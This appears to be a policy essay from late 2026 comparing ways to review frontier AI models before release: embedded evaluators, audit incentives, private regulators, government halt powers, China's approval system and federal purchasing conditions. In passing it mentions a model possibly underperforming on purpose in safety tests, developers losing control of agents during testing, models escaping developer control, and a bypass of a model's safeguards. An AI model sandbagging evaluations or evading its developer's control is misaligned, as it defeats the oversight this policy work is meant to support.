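Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let third-party evaluators work inside their companies, a form of outside review that no state yet requires. Dario Amodei's September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed this for AI companies, and he committed Anthropic to doing it on its own. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026).

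Embedded evaluators could help because outsiders often get a model late and have to hurry. The UK's AI Security Institute ran out of time to finish testing Astra as an agent. An evaluator embedded at OpenAI could have followed the company's tests from the start, read the Safeguards Report before the Safety Advisory Group met, and asked which of the two conflicting findings on cyberattacks the group believed.

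Evaluators who work alongside a company's researchers for two years may come to share their assumptions. Partly for this reason, American bank regulators, who have long kept examiners on site at the largest banks, rotate the lead examiners every few years. An evaluator whose access depends on the company's goodwill also has to consider how the company will react to an unwelcome report. A contract could help by fixing the length of the appointment and preventing the company from ending it because of a finding.

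Outside reviewers also need the right to publish their reports. If the company can edit or withhold them, the public will mostly hear about the reassuring ones. Some details have to stay secret, but a reviewer could still publish its overall conclusion and say that the company had removed something.

A company that lets outside evaluators examine its model hasn't agreed to take their advice, but they could improve a release decision without having a veto. The company could promise to pass any written objection from an evaluator to the people who decide on the release, and to hold the model back until they have answered it in writing. This would be a very small burden for a careful company, and it would come much closer to a deliberation requirement than access alone.

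Since the pledges, officials have considered requiring such arrangements. Six days after Amodei's essay, Newsom ordered a study of whether to place verification organisations on site at frontier developers. The November report then recommended outside verification at every stage. Anthropic said it was encouraged that the report had advanced the discussion of independent evaluation. It has also provided for evaluators in a draft federal bill. Until a legislature acts, either company can withdraw its pledge, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause.

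### When the company chooses and pays

In most of these arrangements, including the audits in the White House Accord and SB 315, the company chooses and pays its reviewer. SB 813 lets a verification organisation accept payment at market rates from the company it assesses, but forbids terms that make the payment depend on the result.

That rule stops only the crudest kind of pressure. Even if the contract contains nothing improper, the auditor knows the company can hire someone else next year. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so that the companies keep working with them. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports his testimony and a possible remedy from the November report, which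 is to have state officials assign the evaluations.

There is unusually good evidence that this sort of remedy can work, though it comes from factories. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, 2013) reports a test of it in the Indian state of Gujarat, which required heavily polluting plants to have an outside auditor measure their emissions every year. As in Illinois, each plant hired and paid its own auditor.

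The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. About half of them kept the ordinary system. For the rest, the researchers and the state's pollution regulator changed several things together:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
- Independent engineers went back to a random sample of plants and repeated the measurements.
- In the second year, part of an auditor's pay depended on accuracy.

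The ordinary system missed most violations. Its auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates, the fine solids in smoke, but the engineers who repeated the measurements found that 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just below the legal limit, which is hard to explain by carelessness.

Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met a standard. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from using better auditors. The plants also cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation (a measure of how much plants differ from each other). The average cut was modest, but the worst polluters made the largest cuts.

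### How much of this applies to AI

The Gujarat experiment is strong evidence that incentives affect audits. Auditors with the same training and instruments reported very different results depending on who hired them, who paid them and whether anyone would check their work. There's no obvious reason to expect AI auditors to be immune. A state could easily copy the central payment system by charging developers a fee and paying the auditors itself.

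Re-checking an audit is harder for AI models than for chimneys. A second engineer can measure a chimney's emissions again and compare them with the legal limit. There is no agreed measure of whether a model is safe enough to release, and two honest evaluators can disagree, as OpenAI and Irregular did about Astra. The Gujarat method would be good at catching an auditor who lied about a result, but much worse at catching one who chose an easy test or wrote a vague conclusion.

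Some parts of an AI audit are more like measuring emissions from a chimney, because they involve facts that someone else can check, such as whether a committee met before the launch and whether it answered a written objection. A government laboratory could also rerun a random sample of an auditor's tests if the company kept the exact version of the model the auditor examined. The evidence from Gujarat therefore gives more support to auditing whether a review took place than to auditing whether its conclusion was right.

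The small number of auditors is another problem. Random assignment works well when there are hundreds of plants and plenty of qualified auditors, but only a handful of companies train frontier models, and an evaluator assigned to one this year might hope for consulting work from it the next. Supporters of outside review disagree about how severe the shortage is. Didech was satisfied that a "robust ecosystem" of auditors was developing, while the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that an independent private market doesn't yet exist.

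They may be thinking of different jobs. A large accounting firm can check whether a company followed its written procedure, but it probably can't tell whether a model is deliberately underperforming on a test of dangerous capabilities. ARI proposes that the government do the independent checking at first, then gradually hand it to government-approved private firms. Governments are also short of experts who can do this checking, but their staff wouldn't depend on developers for future contracts.

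The plants in Gujarat also had good reason to fear an honest report, because the state's regulator could impose heavy penalties and even close them. An Illinois auditor's findings have weaker consequences, since the maximum fine for a first violation is about 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that the audit duty covers. Illinois might therefore learn a great deal about its AI companies from more honest audits without any change in what the companies release.

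### Private regulators

Gillian Hadfield, one of the four experts whom Newsom consulted, is a professor at Johns Hopkins University who works on AI alignment and on new ways to regulate AI. She has argued for giving outside reviewers a much larger role. Hadfield and Jack Clark set out the plan in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). It goes roughly like this:

1. The government sets the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum rate of some kind of accident.
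2. It licenses private regulators that can show their methods are likely to achieve those outcomes.
3. It requires every AI developer to buy the services of one of them.
4. The private regulator writes the detailed rules for its customers, inspects them and enforces the rules.
5. The government checks the outcomes, and suspends or revokes the licence of a regulator that falls short.

Elected officials would still decide how much risk is acceptable, which is a political question, but they wouldn't have to work out how to test a model that didn't exist when they wrote the law. Private regulators could pay salaries closer to those of AI companies and invest in better ways to monitor models. A developer could switch to a regulator that met the same target at lower cost, so regulators would have a reason to keep improving their methods. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which would be one of the regulators'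 customers, but that isn't a reason to dismiss the argument.

Critics worry that licensed regulators would compete by being lenient, since a developer choosing between them may prefer the one that asks fewer questions. Something like this happened with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid agencies to rate their mortgage securities and could switch to another agency, and the agencies gave top ratings to many securities that later collapsed.

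Hadfield and Clark's answer is that the government regulates the regulators. A regulator that attracts customers by being lenient will miss its targets and lose its licence. This should work fairly well for harms that happen often enough to measure, such as fraud committed using chatbots, but it works badly for catastrophes. If the chance of a disaster in a given year is one in 500 under a strict regulator and one in 50 under a lenient one, both will probably have had no disasters after a decade, and the lenient one will have more customers.

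The government could count near misses instead, such as the occasions when a company loses control of its agents during testing. OpenAI told California about more than 80 of these, so there would be incidents to count. But a developer and its regulator would then both look better if the government heard about fewer incidents. If there were only two regulators, officials would also hesitate to revoke a regulator's licence, because half the industry might suddenly need a new one.

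California's recommendations keep Hadfield's licensed private regulators. If the state also assigned them to developers, as the report suggests it might, companies could no longer choose a lenient regulator, but they also couldn't reward a better one with their business. Officials would have to decide which regulators deserved more work. To do that well, they would need staff who understand frontier models, and the government's lack of such staff was a large part of the reason for using private regulators.

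## The case for government review before release

A state needs experts to supervise private reviewers, and those experts could also examine the models directly. Supporters of government review want officials to examine a model before the public can use it, and some want officials to be able to block its release.

The proposals differ mainly in what officials can do if they don't like what they find.

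| Degree of involvement | What the government can do | Example | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary testing | Test a model if the developer offers it | US Executive Order 14409 | In force since June 2026 |
| Mandatory access | Examine every frontier model before release, but not refuse it | Senator Mark Warner's bills | Not law |
| Emergency halt | Stop a model that threatens a catastrophe | The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft bill | Not law |
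| Approval before release | Keep a service closed until it passes a review | China's rules on generative AI | In force since August 2023 |

Under voluntary testing or mandatory access, the company still decides whether to release the model, though officials may first tell it about findings that weigh against release. An emergency power lets the state overrule the company in extreme cases. Only an approval requirement takes the decision away from the company entirely.

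### Testing by invitation

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary scheme for "covered frontier models" (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026). The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count, using a classified test of their cyber capabilities. Developers that join can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other "trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners.

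The order says it doesn't authorise any mandatory licence or permit for new models. Trump had cancelled an earlier signing in May because he feared the text would endanger America's lead over China, according to O'Brien's *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (2026). EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026) reports that a previous draft had allowed 90 days for the review. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the final version.

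The scheme formalised an arrangement from May, when several developers agreed to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, see their models before release. Both arrangements are voluntary. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers decline, if officials define the covered models too narrowly, or if the review is too short to find the risks. The order is also about cyber capabilities, so it might not cover a model that is mediocre at hacking but very good at biology.

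It's hard to judge how well the scheme has worked, because the test is classified and the administration hasn't published the framework. OpenAI promised government tests of GPT-6 Astra in August, the month the framework was due. But outsiders can't tell whether officials objected to anything or, if they did, how OpenAI responded.

The government also showed that summer that it could act without a developer's consent. According to *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way, the government issued an export control directive on 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, that effectively suspended access to Anthropic's Fable 5 worldwide. Another company had found a way around the model's safeguards and told administration officials, who had not been involved in the earlier safety evaluations. The government eventually lifted the restrictions without explaining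 why or saying what had changed to make the model safe.

The United States already had the power to halt models, but no settled process for using it. Sexton sees the episode as a reason to write a proper process into law, though it could also be a warning about how officials use such powers.

### Access without a veto

Mark Warner, the vice-chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, has proposed making access compulsory. His first bill, from July, would require developers to register their frontier models and give the NSA each model's weights (the numbers produced by training that make the model work) at least 21 days before release. PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026) puts the fine for not complying at a minimum of $100,000 a day while the model stays available.

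The bill would also set up an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board within the National Institute of Standards and Technology. It defines a frontier model by its capabilities, not by the computing power used to train it (U.S. Senate, 2026). The definition covers any model that performs, or could be modified to perform, at a high level on tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, economic security, or public health or safety. It would therefore include dangerous models too small to meet a threshold of 10^26 operations. But a developer might not know whether its model qualified until someone had tested it.

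In September Warner introduced another bill with fellow Democrats Brian Schatz and Andy Kim. PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms* (2026) calls it the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act. The bill would create an AI Safety Board with access to models 45 days before release. Opponents blocked it in the Senate on 29 September.

Giving officials access to a model before release is useful even if they can't block the release. Officials who learn that a model can break into a common operating system can warn hospitals and power companies before anyone attacks them. A developer that ignored a written government warning would also find it very hard to convince a court that nobody could have foreseen the harm. And without a veto, officials can't block a release to punish a company they dislike.

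However, a developer could hand over its model, wait 45 days and release it without reading anything the board had written. The law could largely prevent this by requiring the developer to answer the board's objections in writing before release. A company could promise its embedded evaluators the same kind of answer.

Government review also creates a security risk. The Congressional Research Service worries that sensitive details about models will make federal systems a target even under the voluntary scheme. A model's full weights are much more valuable than such details, since a thief who copied them could run the model without its safeguards. Officials could avoid much of this risk by testing the model on the developer's computers.

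### Two versions of an emergency halt

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July with four other sponsors, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). It would require outside audits and assessments and let the Secretary of Commerce stop a model in an emergency. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), by the law firm Baker Botts, summarises a rival draft that Anthropic has shared with members of Congress. The two proposals set similar thresholds for harm but give the decision to different people.

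| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The Secretary of Commerce | A federal judge in Washington, DC, if the Commerce Department asks |
| How much harm | Death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident | Death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage |
| From what | Help that isn't publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon; a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of the developer or a user | A biological weapon, a cyberattack, or the model escaping its developer's control |
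| How likely and how soon | A "foreseeable and material" risk that is "present or impending" | A foreseeable, near-term risk |
| What the order can stop | Development, deployment or internal use | Release or use |

Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the Secretary can start with a provisional order, which takes effect as soon as the developer receives it. Before issuing it, the Secretary must give the developer a chance to respond and fix the problem, unless the danger is too imminent. After the order, the developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days to decide the result. A provisional order can last at most 45 days.

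To keep the model off the market for longer, the Secretary has to issue a final order that gives the facts and reasons in writing. The order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only by making a new finding based on the facts at that time. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who breaks one wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

The Secretary would therefore have to give better reasons for stopping a model than California's SB 53 requires a company to give for releasing one.

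The developer has the least protection at the start of the process. Courts cannot review a provisional order until the Secretary issues a final one, except on constitutional claims. The Secretary also runs the hearing or picks the person who does. A mistaken or malicious order could therefore keep a model off the market for about six weeks before a judge reviewed it.

Under Anthropic's draft, the government would have to persuade a judge before it could stop a model. This needn't be slow, because federal judges can issue temporary orders within hours. The main difference is that the government would have to persuade someone outside the administration. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that after what happened to Fable 5, but other developers and their customers would benefit too. But a judge with no technical background might hesitate to stop a model on evidence that experts found alarming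 but couldn't agree on.

Neither bill provides for a review of every release. Under both, outside assessors must report an imminent danger to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. But as Sexton points out, the FRONTIER Act doesn't require anyone to decide before a model's release whether to block it. If a developer couldn't tell whether its model was deliberately underperforming on safety tests, as OpenAI feared with Astra, the evidence for releasing it would be weak. But that alone wouldn't prove an impending catastrophe, so the Commerce Secretary probably couldn't act.

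Baker Botts notes that no incident the leading companies have disclosed has caused $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. Both triggers concern the risk of such harm, so officials could use the power before any harm occurred. Still, the record suggests that they would rarely use it, and that it would work best as a backstop to some more ordinary kind of review.

A halt order also works only if the company can turn the model off. The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require developers to keep that ability. It would also let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown when a system causes certain catastrophic incidents, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Neither measure would help much with a model whose weights the developer had already published, since nobody could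 recover every copy.

### What the November elections changed

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, by at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). The roundup also cites a Politico report that Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act and might go ahead without Obernolte, who hadn't signed on to the changes. Her version would expand incident reporting, cover AI systems that help to build their successors, and override only weaker state laws. She would have to reintroduce the bill after the current Congress ends in early January. Anthropic's bill was still an early, private draft in November.

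A separate Senate negotiation had stalled by the autumn. The Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar discussed requiring developers to take reasonable precautions against catastrophe. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reported that the plan would let the Commerce Secretary demand proof of those precautions and send in government auditors. The government could also block some models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge the decision in court, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Two weeks later, Cruz told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, that any committee vote would have to wait until after the election.

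Trump is the larger obstacle. He suggested in September that he wouldn't sign new rules for AI, because existing law was enough. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, and the Democrats are about 30 votes short in the House and 11 short in the Senate. Some Republicans clearly want a law, so a veto-proof majority isn't impossible. But unless Trump changes his mind or there is another serious incident, compulsory federal review seems unlikely before he leaves office.

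### American proposals for approval

Sexton wants the United States to go further and require every frontier model to pass a review before release. He would let either CAISI or licensed private organisations review the models, and would give trusted defenders of critical infrastructure access first.

The best-known bill of this kind, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would require developers to submit advanced models to the Energy Department. The bill has the department study nationalisation as one of several options to put to Congress. Reason's *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI* (2026) overstates this power when it objects that the department could nationalise a model it considered too dangerous, so that fewer people would want to build the best ones. The bill makes deployment conditional on taking part in the department's evaluation programme. The department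 might not be able to refuse a developer that had cooperated fully, so the bill may be closer to a requirement to give the government access than to a licensing scheme.

### How China reviews services before they open

China has the main working system of approval. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, binding since 15 August 2023, require a company to complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities before it offers the public a service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice this covers most general chatbots. The process is formally a filing, but it works much like a licence, because regulators test the model themselves and the service can't open until they accept it.

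A technical standard from February 2024, which became a national standard in November 2025, describes the assessment. It lists 31 risks, and the company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering them. The model has to answer acceptably at least 90% of the time. It also has to refuse at least 95% of a set of questions that it ought to refuse, but no more than 5% of a set that it ought to answer. The 5% limit is sensible because without it a company could pass with a model that refused nearly everything.

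Most of the 31 risks concern what a chatbot says. The first group covers content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the state, and others cover discrimination, business ethics and people's legal rights. China's system is therefore good evidence that a state can review many AI services before they launch, but much weaker evidence that it can recognise a model capable of a catastrophe. A model could answer every question about politics acceptably and still be very good at breaking into computers.

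The Cyberspace Administration of China, which runs the system, had accepted 302 services by the end of 2024. It lists the services that pass but not those that fail, so outsiders cannot calculate a refusal rate.

There is some evidence that government review delays releases. Baidu showed its chatbot, Ernie Bot, to invited users in March 2023 but didn't open it to everyone until 31 August, after it had approval. In July 2024 an employee of another Chinese developer told the Financial Times that the company had failed its first review for reasons that weren't very clear, and had passed on the second try. The process took months. One anonymous account can't show what is typical, but if it's accurate, the regulator does refuse some models, and a company may have to guess why, which leaves it little to deliberate about.

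China's separate rules on research ethics look more like a deliberation requirement. Under trial measures in force since December 2023, organisations whose AI research touches on ethically sensitive areas must set up an ethics committee. It needs at least seven members, including experts in the technology, ethics and law, members of both sexes, and people from outside the organisation. Approval requires a two-thirds vote of the members present. Some projects, including highly autonomous decision systems for use where people could get hurt, also need a second review by outside experts. The industry ministry has since moved towards more specific rules for AI, starting with a draft in August 2025.

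These committees have named members who must deliberate and vote. But they review research projects, usually before the work begins, when nobody knows what the finished model will be able to do. The organisation also appoints its own committee, and the measures don't require it to publish the committee's decisions. So it's hard to know how often a committee has stopped a project.

The filing rules don't apply to models that a company keeps for its own use, so a Chinese developer can build a very capable model and run it internally without this review.

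### Why the state might have to do it

Sexton argues that the United States vets cars, medicines and nuclear technology before they reach the public, and should do the same with the most powerful AI models. Cars are a poor example, because American carmakers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards and the government mostly steps in later with recalls. Medicines, airliners and nuclear reactors are better examples, because the government reviews them in advance. It does so because buyers can't judge the danger themselves, and because the harm may be irreversible and can fall on people who never bought the product.

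All of this is also true of frontier models. But models have no equivalent of the load that an aircraft's wing must bear, so it is less clear what a reviewer should check, and a detailed pass mark is harder to justify. This is only a weak objection to requiring a developer to show officials its evidence and answer their questions, which could be useful even without a pass mark.

A better argument for government review is that only a statute can bind every developer that does business in the country. This matters because the companies that most need review are the least likely to volunteer for it.

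Officials also have information that private reviewers mostly don't. An intelligence agency may know which power stations a hostile government has already broken into, or which kinds of biological expertise a terrorist group is missing. It could then recognise that a model's seemingly modest ability was dangerous. Private evaluators could get security clearances, but Sexton expects access to classified information to be more cumbersome for them than for a government agency.

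### Whether officials are up to it

When Sexton wrote, CAISI had a budget of $15 million, which he considers too little for it to assess models systematically. He wants Congress to give it at least $100 million a year. That is about 0.1% of what Anthropic raised from investors in one day in November, so the country can afford it. It's less clear that CAISI could hire the right people, since the developers want them too and can offer shares.

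An agency without enough experts might depend on the company. American aviation regulators let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, and two of the planes crashed after the regulators approved the design. A weak review can be worse than no review if customers take the approval as proof that the product is safe.

Supporters can reply that the agency would learn by doing the work, and that the law could make developers lend it computing power and staff time. Encouragingly, the UK's AI Security Institute already has the expertise to test frontier models, but it lacked time with Astra. A compulsory period of access would help, though 30 days might still be short for a model that works as an agent for many hours at a time.

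The shortage of experts is a much better argument against requiring a licence than against giving officials access. Officials with access only advise the company, so its own reviewers may still catch what the officials miss. Under a licence, the company can't release a model until officials approve it, so gaps in their knowledge lead to delays or mistaken approvals.

### Whether politicians would misuse a veto

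Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute told O'Brien that the June order gave the NSA's director a dangerous amount of discretion, which the government could "weaponize" against companies it was fighting with, such as Anthropic. Anthropic was in a contract dispute with the Pentagon at the time. The directive against Fable 5 came ten days later.

The timing is suspicious, but it doesn't prove that the order was political, since somebody had found a way around the safeguards. Sexton's other evidence is that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar capabilities and got no such order. This evidence is fairly weak, because he relies on how well the models write code, and two models can write code equally well while one has much weaker safeguards. The main problem is that the government never gave reasons, so nobody could check whether it had treated the two companies alike.

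The FRONTIER Act would partly address this by requiring the Secretary to publish the reasons for a final order and to notify Congress within three days of issuing any order. It would also stop every other official, including the president, from restricting a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An administration could still try to get around this limit by citing other grounds, such as ordinary export controls.

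The same power would go to the Commerce Secretary, a member of the president's cabinet. Lau and colleagues report that House Democrats opened an investigation into whether Nvidia shares linked to the Secretary's family had influenced his decisions on chips. The investigation hasn't established that they did, but a law should work even under a Secretary with a conflict of interest. An independent commission with members from both parties would be safer.

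Judicial review is the usual safeguard proposed against political misuse, and it should work quite well against the worst cases, because a judge can ask for the evidence and throw out an order that has none. But the FRONTIER Act requires judges to uphold a final order unless it is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful, so a Secretary with a plausible technical argument would usually win. Anthropic's draft gives developers more protection by requiring the government to go to court first.

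Courts do less to stop the government from misusing review in a company's favor. An administration might approve a model because the developer's executives are friends or donors. The company won't sue, and the FRONTIER Act's emergency procedure gives the public no way to challenge a Secretary who ignores a warning. Requiring the government to publish its objections and the company's answers would help with both problems, since reporters and opposition politicians could see whether a friendly company had been treated more leniently.

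### Whether a licence would protect the biggest companies

Trump asked in September when business leaders had ever called for regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". One answer is that large companies sometimes welcome rules that hurt their smaller competitors more. OpenAI and Anthropic can pay for a long review out of their revenue, while a start-up might run out of money before the review ends. If only a few companies obtained licences, customers would have less choice and the government would depend heavily on them.

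Legislators can limit this by exempting smaller companies. The FRONTIER Act reserves its most demanding assessments for developers that have had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years. But a small company can train a dangerous model too, so the bill lets the Secretary use the emergency power against any developer above the computing threshold. That seems like a reasonable compromise. The state could also review smaller developers' models for free and give them the same deadline as everyone else.

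### What happens when time runs out

Sexton admits that frontier models appear every few months, while agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration can take years to review a product. Delay also harms the public, because the same model that helps an attacker may help a hospital find security flaws in its own network.

But a short review needn't delay a release by much. Four weeks passed between OpenAI's conclusion that Astra might be at the Critical level and the model's restricted release. The government could have done nearly all of its 30-day review in that time, while OpenAI ran its own tests. Warner's 45 days would have delayed the release by a little over two weeks.

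Developers worry more about a review that never ends. The law can prevent this by letting the company go ahead if officials haven't acted by a deadline. American merger control already works this way. Companies planning a large merger must notify the government and usually wait 30 days. Officials can ask for more information, which extends the wait, but they generally have to go to court to stop the deal. A similar AI law would give officials time to object and require them to justify any longer delay.

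If developers could release a model whenever the reviewing agency missed its deadline, an overworked agency would let dangerous models through. America's rules on new chemicals show how much this default matters. Before 2016, a manufacturer could start production if the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) took no action within 90 days. Congress then required the agency to decide on every new chemical, and the Government Accountability Office found that the EPA met the deadline less than a tenth of the time between 2017 and 2022.

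A legislature could set different defaults for what happens if the government has not decided by the end of the review period. Most models could be released then, as long as the company had answered any objections in writing. For a model that its own developer places at the highest danger level, as OpenAI did with Astra, the company could be required to keep waiting, with a right to ask a judge for a decision within a few days. Developers might then become reluctant to classify their models as dangerous, so officials would need the power to make that classification themselves.

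## The case for making review a condition of purchase, insurance or investment

Supporters of this approach want AI developers' customers, insurers and investors to demand evidence of a serious safety review before doing business with them. A customer can ask for a review in its next contract, while a legislature may take years to decide who should review a frontier model. Governments are the obvious place to start because they buy a lot of software and already attach conditions to their purchases.

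One advantage of these conditions is that they can be introduced quickly. The Office of Management and Budget, which sets purchasing policy for US federal agencies, issued a memo on buying language models on 11 December 2025 and gave agencies three months to update their procedures.

A purchasing condition is also easier to defend in court than a law that makes every developer publish its reasons, since buyers can generally choose what to buy. The defence is weaker if the condition covers more than the purchase. In 2013 the Supreme Court struck down a rule that required groups receiving federal money to fight AIDS to adopt a policy opposing prostitution, because it controlled what they said outside the funded work. A condition on the model an agency buys is therefore easier to defend than a condition on everything the developer sells.

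### How a purchasing condition works

1. The agency puts the requirement in its solicitation, the document that invites companies to bid.
2. The supplier signs an attestation, a formal statement that it has done what the agency requires.
3. The supplier hands over documents that support the attestation.
4. The contract lets the agency check, for example by testing the model or reading internal records.
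5. If the supplier has failed to comply, the agency can reject the product, withhold payment or end the contract. In serious cases the government can exclude the company from new contracts for several years.

Under the False Claims Act, a company that knowingly makes a false attestation to the federal government about something material to payment can owe three times the government's loss, plus penalties. An employee who knows about the deception can bring the case and usually keeps 15% to 30% of the money recovered. California's SB 53 protects whistleblowers from retaliation but doesn't offer them a reward.

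Federal buyers have set conditions on how suppliers develop their products before. A 2022 policy required software producers to attest that they followed secure development practices. In January 2026 the Office of Management and Budget withdrew the policy and left the matter to each agency. Purchasing conditions are a fragile way to bind developers because an administration can drop one as quickly as it can adopt one.

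### What a deliberation clause would say

A clause written to meet the four-question test could be quite short.

| Question | What the contract would say |
|---|---|
| Who must deliberate? | A named group reviews each new model before the agency receives it. At least one member doesn't answer to anyone responsible for sales. |
| On what record? | The group receives all the test results, including those of external evaluators, and a written case against release. The supplier records the objections, the answers and who disagreed. |
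| Who can stop the release? | The supplier can't deliver the model until the group approves it, and the agency can still refuse it. |
| What follows if the company skips the step? | The agency can reject the model, stop paying and end the contract. The promise to hold the review is material to payment. |

Agency staff could read the record at the company's offices, which would reduce the risk of leaks.

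The third answer is the weakest, because an agency that refuses to buy a model can't keep it from everyone else. The clause would still affect the public release if the agency wanted the model on launch day, since a developer would be unlikely to hold separate reviews for the government and its other customers. If the agency was willing to wait, the developer could sell the model to the public first and hold the review later, when nobody would have much reason to reach an awkward conclusion.

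### What governments ask for now

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued two general memos on 3 April 2025 (Department of Energy, 2026) and another, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, that December (Vought, 2025). The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies use, has proposed its own terms.

| Rule | What it asks for | Does it reach the release decision? |
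|---|---|---|
| OMB memo M-25-21 (April 2025) | Agencies must test AI and assess its effects before putting it to "high-impact" uses | No, it covers the agency's decision to use the AI |
| OMB memo M-25-22 (April 2025) | Contracts must protect government data and avoid dependence on one supplier | No |
| OMB memo M-26-04 (December 2025) | Suppliers of language models must provide documents showing that the models are truthful and politically neutral | No |
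| GSA's proposed clause (March 2026) | Suppliers must let the government use their AI for any lawful purpose | No, but it would restrict the limits a developer can set |
| California's orders (2023 and 2026) | Suppliers describe generative AI products on a fact sheet; officials must design certifications on issues such as illegal content, bias and civil rights | No |

M-26-04 has most of the provisions a deliberation clause would need. Every supplier of a language model must provide its acceptable use policy, guidance for users, a way to report bad outputs, and a summary document such as a system card. An agency can also ask how the developer trained the model, what its filters block and how the model scored on tests for bias. Vought advises agencies to make these requirements material to payment, so that they can end the contract if a supplier refuses to fix a problem.

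But the memo uses these mechanisms to check for political bias and inaccuracy. A system card as brief about the release decision as GPT-6 Astra's would probably satisfy it, as under SB 53. The memo also doesn't apply to national security systems, and it expires after two years unless OMB extends it. The government could demand a developer's record of objections in much the same way as it can demand bias tests, so the omission reflects the administration's priorities more than any limit on its purchasing power.

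M-25-21 comes closest to requiring deliberation, and it binds the buyer rather than the developer. Before an agency uses AI for something high-impact, such as deciding who gets a benefit, it must write an impact assessment, have someone in the agency who didn't work on the system review it, and have an official sign to accept the risk. Few of the procedures developers have published are as clear about who is responsible.

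### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A large buyer can also press a developer to loosen its safeguards, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic in 2026.

The U.S. military had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 the company won a two-year Defense Department agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the department allowed offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn the department asked the company to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two prohibitions, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials that the company's training and testing had not shown Claude to be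 safe for either use. The company also had moral objections, but the dispute was partly about a developer's own safety assessment.

On 24 February Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it didn't, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours.

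The Pentagon had a serious argument. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, concedes that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier of critical military technology keeping control over its lawful uses. Commanders need to know that their software will work, and voters didn't elect Anthropic. This is a good reason to buy from another supplier, but a much weaker reason to stop a contractor from using Claude for work unrelated to the military.

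The government relied on two statutes, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, denied it due process, and misused a statute about adversaries who might sabotage military systems. The department was still free to choose another supplier.

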